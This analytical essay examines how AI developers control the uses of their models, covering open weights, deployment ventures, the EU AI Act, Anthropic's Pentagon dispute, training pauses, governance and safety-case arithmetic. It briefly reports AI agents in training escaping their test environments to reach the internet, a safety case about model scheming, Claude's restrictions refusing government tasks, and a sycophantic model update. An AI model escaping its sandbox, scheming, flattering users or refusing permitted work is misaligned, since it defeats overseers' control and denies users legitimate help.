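Developers have the least control over open-weight models, because anyone who has a copy can run it without going through the developer. A developer can withdraw the licence and sue, but it cannot delete the copies. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's military had adapted a version of Meta's Llama, although Meta's licence prohibited military use. A company that hosts an open-weight model can enforce rules on its own service, but a customer who dislikes them can use the same model elsewhere.

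### Why driving systems are easier to restrict

A developer of self-driving technology can leave the vehicle, the passengers or both to others and still decide where the system works. People in Austin and Atlanta book Waymo's cars through Uber, which also arranges cleaning and charging, but Waymo decides which streets the cars may use. Kodiak's customers own their trucks and choose the cargo. GM's Super Cruise works only on roads that GM has mapped.

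A developer can reliably enforce a limit on use only if the system can check whether it is being followed. A self-driving truck can detect from its position that it has left the approved route, and it can stop. A language model that receives a patient's question cannot detect whether a nurse will read the answer, because the clinic controls that and could instruct the model to assume a nurse will.

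Driver assistance is somewhere between the two. The carmaker can restrict the roads on which the system works, but the intended use also requires an attentive driver. The car can monitor the driver's eyes and hands, though these are imperfect evidence of attention. A fleet owner can add rules for its drivers and enforce them, but a private owner has no employer to do this.

### What happens when developers send their own engineers?

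OpenAI and Anthropic have also started doing the integrator's work themselves. Both employ "forward-deployed engineers", who work with a client, often on site, to find tasks for the model and connect it to the client's systems.

In May 2026 each developer announced a separate company for this work. Anthropic founded its venture with the private equity firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs. The venture is meant to serve mid-sized businesses such as regional health systems. OpenAI kept majority control of its venture, the OpenAI Deployment Company, which started with more than $4 billion from investors led by the private equity firm TPG. OpenAI also agreed to buy Tomoro, a consultancy with about 150 engineers and other deployment staff.

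Developers could learn much more from these ventures about how clients use their models. An engineer who spent three months at the clinic would probably notice that no nurse was checking the answers. The engineer could also see whether an employer had kept the staff whose work an agent took over, which the developer cannot learn from usage logs. Because the engineer helps set permissions, the developer also gains some of the control it otherwise leaves to integrators.

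The same arrangement could tie the developer more closely to its clients' aims. The client pays for the project and decides what counts as success. If a health system wants to cut the cost of billing, engineers will work on billing, whatever the developer has promised about medical discovery. What the engineers learn may then influence the next product, so these projects are another way for customers to shape what the developer builds.

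The investors also have an interest in how the AI is used. A private equity firm buys companies and tries to make them more profitable before it sells them. Suppose such a firm owns a chain of clinics and 10% of a deployment venture. The chain pays the venture $1 million for a project that saves $3 million a year in wages. The firm gains from the savings as owner of the clinics, and recovers a little of the fee through its share of the venture. It has good reason to recommend the project, and the staff who lose their jobs have no say in it.

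A developer can see more of how a client uses its AI and also become more closely tied to that client, since an engineer can fully understand the use and still not want to object to it. The case that ties will become closer seems stronger at the outset, because payment creates them automatically, while seeing more improves oversight only if the engineer is allowed to report a problem and the developer then acts. Client confidentiality could prevent the engineer from reporting, and fear of losing the client could discourage the developer from acting. Anthropic and OpenAI could strengthen the case for oversight by publishing how many projects they had refused, changed or stopped because of what their engineers saw.

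### When a customer becomes the legal provider

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company that changes the intended purpose of an AI system already on the market in a way that makes it high-risk becomes the system's legal provider and must answer for the change. High-risk systems include those intended for use in eight listed areas, such as recruitment, education and the administration of justice, and safety components of certain regulated products.

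An employer that uses an office assistant to filter job applications, as in the Copilot example, takes on the duties of a provider under the Act. These include managing risks, keeping technical documentation, designing for human oversight and assessing whether the system complies, and the employer must carry them out without having seen how the system was trained or tested.

The EU amended Article 25 in 2026 to address this problem. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that the original provider must now give the new one enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and allow targeted access for testing.

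But the original provider owes none of this help if it has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system into a high-risk one. This gives developers another reason to ban high-risk uses. If a customer ignores the ban, it has to make the system comply without any legal right to assistance, even though it has the least information about the system.

Draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026 would limit this escape. They treat a general-purpose system as high-risk from the start unless its provider explicitly limits the intended purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if those materials indicate that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. The original provider would then have a provider's duties even if no customer had changed anything.

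Article 25 matters most for finished products such as office assistants. It has little effect on a software firm that builds its own recruitment tool on a model from an API, because the firm is normally the tool's provider from the start. It also has little effect on self-driving vehicles, which the Act mostly leaves to separate EU rules on vehicle approval.

Osmond and Jego object that the Act's division between providers and "deployers", the organisations that use a system, breaks down for agents. A deployer can take an open-weight model, run it in a loop and connect it to a live database, creating a system the model's developer never designed. The provider can often be identified under the Act, since the company that assembled the system is the obvious candidate. It is less clear who should be responsible for a failure that neither the model nor the database connection would have caused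 alone.

Gardhouse and colleagues explain why no single company can manage such risks. A model's developer is best placed to stop the model from reproducing sensitive training data, since otherwise every integrator would have to build the same safeguard. But the developer cannot foresee problems that arise only with a particular client's tools and records. They conclude that companies along the chain must share information both before and after deployment, which is difficult if the developer cannot see the traffic and the client does not know who the developer is.

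These duties do not apply yet. In June 2026, the European Parliament and the Council adopted amendments that postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, Article 25, which transfers a provider's high-risk duties, has little to transfer. An employer who turns an office assistant into a recruitment filter today must still obey discrimination and data protection law, but does not yet have a high-risk provider's duties under the AI Act.

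## Can a developer hold to its purpose when revenue points elsewhere?

Until the EU's high-risk rules apply, a developer that wants to keep its systems to their stated purpose must often choose to turn down money. If mission and commercial success "advance together", as OpenAI says, developers should rarely have to make that choice.

### The case that revenue serves the mission

There are good reasons to think that pursuing revenue is usually compatible with a developer's purpose. Revenue pays for research, as Anthropic's accounts show. Safety researchers also need access to the most capable models, which are expensive to build, because some flaws may appear only in those models.

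Revenue can also give a careful developer influence over its rivals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this the "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over. He writes that once a few candidates have done so, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. The method works best for the leading company, and a company needs revenue to stay in the lead.

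Buyers also value reliability. An asset manager whose agent emails the wrong people could face prosecution, so the firm has reason to pay more for an agent that keeps to its task. But customers pay mainly for reliability that protects them. A drug company gains little from a filter that stops a stranger from using the same model to build a biological weapon, and it loses something whenever the filter blocks its own scientists.

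Amodei concedes that there is "a real tension", because a company that leads also speeds up the whole field. Critics can add that a developer becomes more dependent on revenue as it grows. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year and has committed to spend $6 billion. It can lose $4 billion in sales before it has to find money elsewhere. If it earns $50 billion a few years later and has committed $47 billion, it can lose only $3 billion.

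The need for revenue can pull a developer away from its purpose even if its managers' values never change, since they may have made spending commitments to pursue that purpose. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. The $131 billion it held before its share sale would cover about a sixth of that, and most of the rest will have to come from customers.

### What would tell the two views apart?

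Both views predict that a developer will keep its promises when that is profitable, so the best way to test them is to look at promises that cost money to keep. If revenue gives a developer more freedom, we would expect it to turn down larger sums as it grows. If revenue makes it more dependent, we would expect it to start accepting uses it once refused, especially when refusing would make its spending commitments hard to meet.

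Refusing a deal is good evidence that a developer holds to its purpose only if the developer knew what it stood to lose and did not expect to earn the money back in some other way. We would also need to know which doubtful deals it accepted. Companies have more reason to publicise the deals they refuse than the doubtful ones they accept, so the public record probably makes them look more principled than they are.

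### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's best-documented refusal concerns the US Defense Department. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a detailed history. Defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

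That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, an objection that might disappear as models improve. He objected to surveillance partly because AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough.

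Anthropic and the Pentagon also clashed over an actual operation. In February 2026, news organisations reported that the military had used Claude through the software contractor Palantir during the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a supplier about Claude's use in a military operation. The record does not show whether the concern was legal, moral or technical. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it.

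On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products might be sabotaged. He also said he might instead declare Claude essential to national security and force Anthropic to provide it without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed in early March.

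### What did the refusal cost?

The $200 million agreement was small for Anthropic, but the threatened ban put much more revenue at risk. Anthropic estimated in court that it could lose 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026. A $3 billion loss would equal about 19% of a year's revenue at the pace of early 2026. Anthropic has grown so much since then that it would be about 6% of 2026 revenue if the fourth quarter matches the third.

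Anthropic had reason to give the court a high estimate of its losses, and the actual loss was probably much smaller. More than 100 business customers contacted the company because they were worried about the ban, and one partner replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. But Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March, and Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than quadrupled between the first quarter and the third.

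The refusal still counts in Anthropic's favour, because Amodei knew about the threat when he refused. The company may have expected some benefit, such as easier recruitment. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief on its side, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). But a possible gain in reputation was worth much less than the government's business, especially with the company's access to defence contractors also at risk.

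The dispute gives less support to the idea of a Race to the Top, because Anthropic kept its own limits without persuading its competitors to adopt them. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns, and rivals later accepted the terms Anthropic had refused.

Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing these limits. It could not see the military's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The limits were contract terms, and Anthropic could act on them only if it learned of a violation.

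### The government's case

The government's best argument is that elected officials should decide how the military uses a lawful tool, because they answer to voters for military decisions and Anthropic's executives do not. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a vendor supplying a critical tool while keeping control over its lawful uses.

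According to Michael, Anthropic offered to consider exceptions to its limits, but the Pentagon would have had to call the company for approval in real time. A commander in the middle of an operation might not be able to wait for an answer.

The Pentagon also denied that it wanted to do what Anthropic feared. WFMD, a Maryland radio station, quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, the two limits would have restricted little that the Pentagon wanted to do, and it objected mainly to letting a supplier set them. But Anthropic had little reason to rely on a denial that the Pentagon would not put in the contract.

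These arguments support buying from someone else more clearly than they support banning contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic.

### Why did two courts disagree?

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. She also doubted that officials feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had written to Amodei about a possible agreement: "I think we are very close here." Government agencies later sought access to Mythos, Anthropic's new model.

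On 25 September, a D.C. Circuit appeals panel ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case. In the majority's view, the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. Lin had discussed one such refusal at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem.

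The two cases concern different laws. The law in Lin's case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, while the law in the D.C. Circuit case covers "any person". The judges also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin thought the government had acted because of what Anthropic said in public, while the D.C. Circuit thought it had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

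Some of Lin's and the D.C. Circuit's findings about the technology are compatible. Lin emphasised that Anthropic cannot change a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the D.C. Circuit was concerned with what Anthropic builds into a model during training, before the Pentagon receives it.

The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of defence work, while Lin's ruling rejects the wider ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) argues that the panel relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*,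 Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

### Refusing advertising

In February 2026 Anthropic promised to keep ads out of Claude and advertised the promise during the Super Bowl. Keeping ads out probably cost it much less than the Pentagon dispute could have. If Claude had 50 million weekly users and its ads earned about $1 a year from each, as ChatGPT's did at the August rate, they would bring in $50 million a year, less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace. Even at OpenAI's Cyber Monday rate, the share would be about 0.2%.

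Anthropic's promise not to run ads may attract subscribers who dislike them, so we can't infer much from it about what the company would do if a larger share of its income were at stake. A similar promise would cost OpenAI much more, because it has far more free users to pay for.

### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first large stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to guard against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research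 on more capable models.

Anthropic's training delay is some evidence against the view that its dependence on revenue already controls its decisions. Mowshowitz had interpreted the company's October prospectus to mean that it would slow development only if the rest of the industry did too, but a month later it announced a delay alone. However, Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, points out that the announcement came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. Anthropic already had the money from the share sale, so we cannot tell whether it would have accepted a lower share price in order to delay.

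It is also unclear how much Anthropic loses by the delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic can keep selling its existing models. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asks whether the pause is just the normal gap between training runs. Another notes that Anthropic is also moving many researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, which would be harder to explain as a normal gap. A training schedule from before the decision would show whether a gap was already planned.

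Anthropic's six-week training delay may do little for safety. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The estimate is so short because Anthropic continues its other research and development during the delay and can use the results when pretraining begins.

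The 14-day wait could matter more. The AI Futures Project estimates that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and that of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Under the same model, that would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. All these estimates are very uncertain.

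An estimate of the delay to dangerous capabilities doesn't measure what Anthropic gave up. A company could lose a lot of revenue for a delay of a few days, or very little for a delay of months. The pause on new releases may be the more expensive step, because Anthropic can't earn revenue from customers for a model they can't use.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped more of its work than Anthropic did, but for less time and after an incident. On 20 September 2026, an AI agent in training found a gap in its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that work resumed on 1 October, after 11 days.

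This was OpenAI's second such pause. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company had paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. According to *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026), the security improvements OpenAI made after the first incident had proved insufficient.

| | OpenAI, September 2026 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
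|---|---|---|
| Reason | An agent reached the internet | No incident, according to Amodei |
| Work stopped | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Pretraining of the next model |
| Length | 11 days | At least six weeks |
| Other research on capabilities | Partly stopped | Continues |

OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to stop, since another escape could have harmed outsiders, brought lawsuits and frightened customers. Anthropic had no incident to respond to, so its delay looks more voluntary. But the delay may have hurt Anthropic less commercially because OpenAI, its main rival, had just lost time to its own pauses.

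### Who can make a company keep to its purpose?

The executives who announced these refusals and delays could change their minds or leave. Anthropic and OpenAI also have legal structures meant to protect their purposes from commercial pressure.

| Structure | Power | Who can enforce or use it | Has it overruled a commercial decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation | Directors must weigh the mission against profit | Shareholders with large enough holdings | No publicly known case at either company |
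| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | The trustees | No publicly known case |
| Anthropic's founder share | 50.1% of votes on general shareholder matters | The seven founders | No publicly known case; the founders already run the company |
| OpenAI Foundation | Appoints and removes the business's directors; can halt releases | Its own board; California through a contract | No clear case, though its predecessor board removed Altman in 2023 |

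As public benefit corporations, both companies may turn down money for the sake of their missions, but the law doesn't require them to. The shareholders who can sue usually want higher earnings, so they are unlikely to sue a company for putting revenue ahead of its mission.

Anthropic's Trust is meant to be more independent. The Anthropic prospectus describes trustees with no financial interest in the company and expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security. They do not approve individual products or contracts. If they thought Anthropic had accepted a contract that betrayed its purpose, they could replace directors, and the new board could then overrule or dismiss the executives. This remedy is powerful but slow, and trustees may hesitate to use it over a single sale.

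Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Many employees own shares, so they gain from growth, though they may also have joined because of the mission. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust will control the company once enough founders have left, but considers it better suited to ordinary corporate governance than to AI safety.

The founder share lets Anthropic's founders outvote all the other shareholders, even if every one of them voted to demand that the company accept the Pentagon's terms. But founders who had come to put revenue first could use the share just as effectively. They cannot use it to elect or remove the directors that the Trust chooses, and this limit is the main check on them while the Trust's powers last.

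In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Employees had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares depended on the company's survival. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The dispute showed that a board with full legal authority can lose if the staff and a major investor oppose it, although it was not openly about a commercial decision.

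Public officials have had more success. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would give up control of the business, but it dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. This is the clearest case of outsiders helping to change a major commercial plan in the nonprofit's favour, although OpenAI still got a structure more attractive to investors.

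The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the business. When the new structure took effect in October 2025, nearly all the same people sat on both boards, so if the Foundation's directors had overruled the business's board, they would mostly have been overruling themselves. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Foundation's safety committee. The committee can halt the release of a model. When asked in late 2025 whether it had ever done so, Kolter declined to say because its proceedings are confidential.

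## How does a safety case depend on intended use, and when does that fail?

A committee with the power to halt a model's release can use a safety case to judge whether the model is safe enough. The method dates from 1965 in the British nuclear industry, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include it in their safety frameworks. Most safety cases depend partly on a description of how people will use the system. If customers use it differently, the conclusion that it is safe enough can become false even though the system has not changed and every test result is still correct.

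### What is in a safety case?

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) breaks a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, evidence is test results and other data, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The safety case also describes the setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes a definition from safety engineering under which a system must be safe "for a given application in a given operating environment".

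The developer of a chatbot that explains hospital letters to patients might claim that fewer than three conversations in a million lead to serious harm. The evidence is a trial of ten million conversations, 19 of which led to serious harm. The setting is use by adults who have received a letter and have a doctor to ask. The argument is that future conversations will resemble those in the trial, so the harm rate will be about the same. If patients begin to ask the chatbot whether their chest pain is serious, the trial results remain true but no longer support the claim, because the new conversations differ from those in the trial.

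Developers sometimes leave out the argument that connects a safety case's evidence to its claims. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published example in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence. Without the argument, a reader cannot see what the safety case assumes about how the system will be used.

The setting is also harder to describe for AI than for an aircraft. Lee and colleagues point out that a model's behaviour depends heavily on the prompts, tools and working habits around it. Aircraft software stays frozen after certification, but they note that a company that builds on someone else's model may find that the developer has updated it.

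### Where do assumptions about use come in?

Safety engineers define the system and its setting before they list the hazards, or potential sources of harm. The letter chatbot's developer would list a wrong explanation of "benign", but probably not a heart attack that the chatbot mistakes for indigestion, because the developer doesn't expect people to describe symptoms.

The list of hazards then determines the tests, so nobody checks how the chatbot responds to chest pain if chest pain is not on the list. A threshold for severity can also narrow the list. Feakins and colleagues note that one influential framework for AI safety cases covers only catastrophes, with thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. A model that flatters its users into bad decisions could pass such a review, because its harms are smaller and more scattered.

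The developer also has to assume how often each hazard will arise, because a hazard can be acceptable if it is rare but not if it is common. This assumption matters even if the list of hazards is complete and the tests are perfect.

Some safety cases try to avoid assumptions about intended use by arguing that the model is incapable of the harm. Google DeepMind published one about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers do not share. If a model cannot scheme well enough to do severe damage, what customers ask of it should matter much less. But *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that the case's main claim was very broad and left unclear whether it covered people misusing a scheming model, or harm from mistakes. The reviewers could not tell whether Google had used the document to decide whether to release Gemini 2.5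 or had written it only as research.

The claim also applied only to use inside Google. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines whether a customer, which it calls RobotCorp, could rely on the same case for its own product, and finds that this restriction was one of several obstacles. It also predicts that arguments from inability will soon stop working for the most capable models. A developer could argue instead that its model is aligned and so would not cause harm in any setting, but the paper identifies no safety case that makes this argument for a customer. Until one exists, developers will probably have to rely more on safeguards and on assumptions about who uses the model and for what.

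### What counts as the intended purpose in law?

Under the EU AI Act, a system's "intended purpose" is the use the provider describes in its own materials, including advertising. Predictable use outside that purpose is "reasonably foreseeable misuse", whether it results from human behaviour or from interaction with other AI systems.

The Act's definition of intended purpose does not include how customers actually use a system. If 40% of the chatbot's conversations were about symptoms, its intended purpose would still be to explain letters, as long as the provider consistently described it that way in its materials. The symptom questions would be misuse that the provider could easily foresee. The Act also defines a system's "performance" as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so the chatbot could give terrible advice about chest pain and still perform well in the legal sense.

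*Article 9* of the Act (European Commission) requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify the known and foreseeable risks of using it as intended. The provider must then evaluate the risks that may emerge from intended use and foreseeable misuse, along with any that monitoring reveals after launch. Before launch, the provider must test the system against thresholds "appropriate to the intended purpose".

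The article is not entirely clear about whether providers must address risks from misuse. One clause requires measures against the risks found in the identification step, which mentions only intended use. A later paragraph requires the provider to eliminate or reduce, as far as technically feasible, the risks it has identified and evaluated, which would include those from misuse. The broader reading seems more sensible. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2022), which analysed a draft of the article, describes it as a backup meant to catch risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, and a backup that ignored misuse would miss many of them.

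Providers also have little official guidance on which thresholds are appropriate. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the standards for high-risk systems. They have published one standard, on quality management, and are still working on the rest.

### Can a general-purpose system have an intended purpose?

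The Act describes a general-purpose AI system as one that can serve "a variety of purposes". Rules that depend on one purpose are hard to apply to such a system. An error in one answer out of 50 may be acceptable when a chatbot writes birthday poems, but it could be unlawful when the same chatbot ranks job applicants.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) address part of the problem by treating a broadly marketed system as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. The guidelines are not binding. They help settle which rules apply, but they do not cover how often each use will occur, which the provider needs to know to estimate the total risk. The European Parliament's briefing explains that the Act instead regulates the general-purpose models underneath these systems according to their capabilities.

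Osmond and Jego argue that a fixed intended purpose makes even less sense for agents. An agent chooses its own steps towards a goal, so they think the developer cannot foresee any of them. This goes too far, because a developer can foresee a kind of action without foreseeing each instance. Nobody could have predicted which 220 people Voroshilov's agent would email, but it was easy to predict that an agent with a contact list and an email tool might write to the wrong people.

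### How can harm rise if no use becomes more dangerous?

The expected number of harms depends on the number of uses, N, and on the share s and harm rate h of each kind of use:

Expected harm = N × (s₁h₁ + s₂h₂ + …)

The chatbot might have two uses. In use A, it explains a letter, and one conversation in a million leads to serious harm. In use B, it advises on symptoms, and 20 in a million do. In its safety case, the developer declares a mix of 95% A and 5% B, which gives 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95 harms per million conversations. If the actual mix is 60% A and 40% B, the rate is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 20 = 8.6 per million, about 4.4 times as high. If the number of conversations also grows tenfold, total harm is about 44 times as high, though the harm rate for each use has not changed.

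The claim of fewer than three harms per million holds only while symptom questions stay below about 10.5% of conversations. The safety case assumes customers' use will stay under that limit, and better testing of the model would not make that assumption more secure.

Revenue could push the mix past the limit. At invented prices of one cent for each letter explained and ten cents for each symptom question, the declared mix would earn the developer $14,500 per million conversations and the actual mix $46,000. A manager who looked only at income would see a product doing three times as well. The shift would be just as harmful if it earned the developer nothing, but a developer that profits from it has less reason to look for it or reverse it.

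The formula treats all harms as equally severe. Safety engineers usually define risk as a combination of a harm's likelihood and severity, so a fuller version would multiply each harm rate by that harm's severity.

### Four ways the assumption fails

The share of each use can change, the volume can grow, an untested use can appear, or the system can reach people the developer did not design the safeguards for. The table applies each change separately to the same chatbot, then combines the first two.

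| What changes | Harms per million | Conversations a month | Harms a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.95 | 10 million | 19.5 |
| Mix shifts to 60% A and 40% B | 8.6 | 10 million | 86 |
| Volume grows tenfold | 1.95 | 100 million | 195 |
| Untested use takes 1% of conversations and harms 500 in a million | 6.9 | 10 million | 69 |
| Safeguard weakens, so use B harms 80 in a million | 4.95 | 10 million | 49.5 |
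| Mix shifts and volume grows | 8.6 | 100 million | 860 |

In 2025, OpenAI noted that people were increasingly using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which is an example of a shift in the mix of uses. OpenAI didn't publish each use's share or harm rate, so we can't calculate how much difference this shift made.

A change in the mix of uses can also make a product look safer than it is. Suppose the chatbot has reached 86 harms a month on 10 million conversations, and its developer then sells the same model to software firms. They add 30 million coding requests a month, which cause only three more harms. The average falls from 8.6 per million to about 2.2, so the developer can again say that it is below three per million, even though patients are in as much danger as before. Coding makes up much of the traffic on some developers' APIs, so an average over all requests would reveal little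 about the risk to people who ask about their health.

Growth in use can also invalidate a safety case, though less obviously, if the case limits total harm rather than harm per conversation. If each conversation is as safe and useful as before, ten times as many conversations bring ten times the benefit as well as ten times the harm. A limit on harm per conversation would still be met, just as we don't usually say that an airline has become less safe because it flies more.

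For catastrophes, however, the total risk across all uses matters. If each use has a one in 100 million chance of causing a disaster, and the chances are independent, ten million uses carry a risk of about 10%, and a hundred million carry a risk of about 63%. A developer whose sales grow as fast as Anthropic's did in 2026 could go from 10% to 63% within a couple of years. Growth can also raise harm rates, because a team that reviews 1,000 suspicious conversations a day will miss more of them when there are 10,000.

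An untested use can do a lot of damage even if it is rare. In the table, it makes up only 1% of conversations but more than triples the harm, because the developer has built no protection against it. It is also the hardest failure to estimate, because the harm rate of an untested use is unknown. Kodiak reduces this problem by having separate safety cases for the oilfield and the interstate.

Safeguards can fail even when the use and its share stay the same. Suppose symptom questions would harm 200 people in a million without a filter, and the filter prevents 90% of that harm, leaving the 20 in a million of the original estimate. If the developer tuned the filter on adults' questions, and teenagers who describe their symptoms differently start to use the chatbot, the filter might prevent only 60% of the harm, and the rate would rise to 80 in a million. OpenAI's safety tests before the sycophantic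 update had a related weakness, because they focused on malicious users.

Some of these failures are harder to detect than others. A developer can see growth in volume from its bills. It can see a shift in the mix of uses if it sorts conversations by subject, but an untested use may end up under "other". A weakened safeguard may not show up in usage figures at all, so someone has to find out what happened to the users afterwards.

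### Why a driving system can refuse and an API mostly cannot

A driving system's operational design domain is a technical version of intended use. If a driverless vehicle cannot stay inside that domain, it must stop safely without human help. If freeways are outside the domain, the vehicle drives no freeway miles, however much a customer would pay for the trip.

Enforcing a self-driving vehicle's operating domain works best for limits the vehicle can measure easily, such as its position. Fog is harder, because the vehicle has to detect it partly with the same cameras that the fog obscures. The domain also restricts customers much more than it restricts the developer. Waymo can add freeways to its service when it thinks the system is ready, and it has a commercial reason to, since longer trips bring in more money.

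Even a perfectly enforced domain limits only which conditions can occur, not how often each one does. Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers is much larger in Phoenix than in San Francisco, so moving cars from one city to the other would change its average advantage even if every car stayed within its domain.

The domain also doesn't specify whom the vehicle serves. A robotaxi can take a patient to hospital or replace a bus ride, on the same street at the same speed. It can carry a child travelling alone, or a passenger who collapses on the way, without changing whether the road and weather are suitable. Cargo matters too, because a truck full of chlorine may be no more likely to crash than one full of sand, but the crash would be far worse. The domain also has no bearing on Google's promise to reduce traffic, because a robotaxi that drives nearly half its miles empty can still stay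 within its domain.

An API has much weaker limits on use. The developer relies on customers to follow its terms, and its filters can check the text of a request but often not the reason someone sent it. A nurse and a worried parent might use the same words to ask for the largest safe dose of a painkiller for a small child. The nurse can check the answer against a chart, while the parent may act on it immediately.

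Filters also make mistakes, and when the forbidden use is rare, they can block far more legitimate requests than forbidden ones. If 100 requests in a million are forbidden, a filter that catches 95% of them and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will stop 95 forbidden requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones. The developer can make the filter less strict to avoid annoying paying customers, but then it will miss more forbidden requests.

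| | Driverless vehicle | Foundation model API | Enterprise agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main limit on use | Operational design domain | Terms of service and filters | Permissions and limits on tools |
| Who sets it | Developer | Developer | Employer or integrator |
| What software can check | Position, speed, some weather | Text of the request | Files opened, people contacted |
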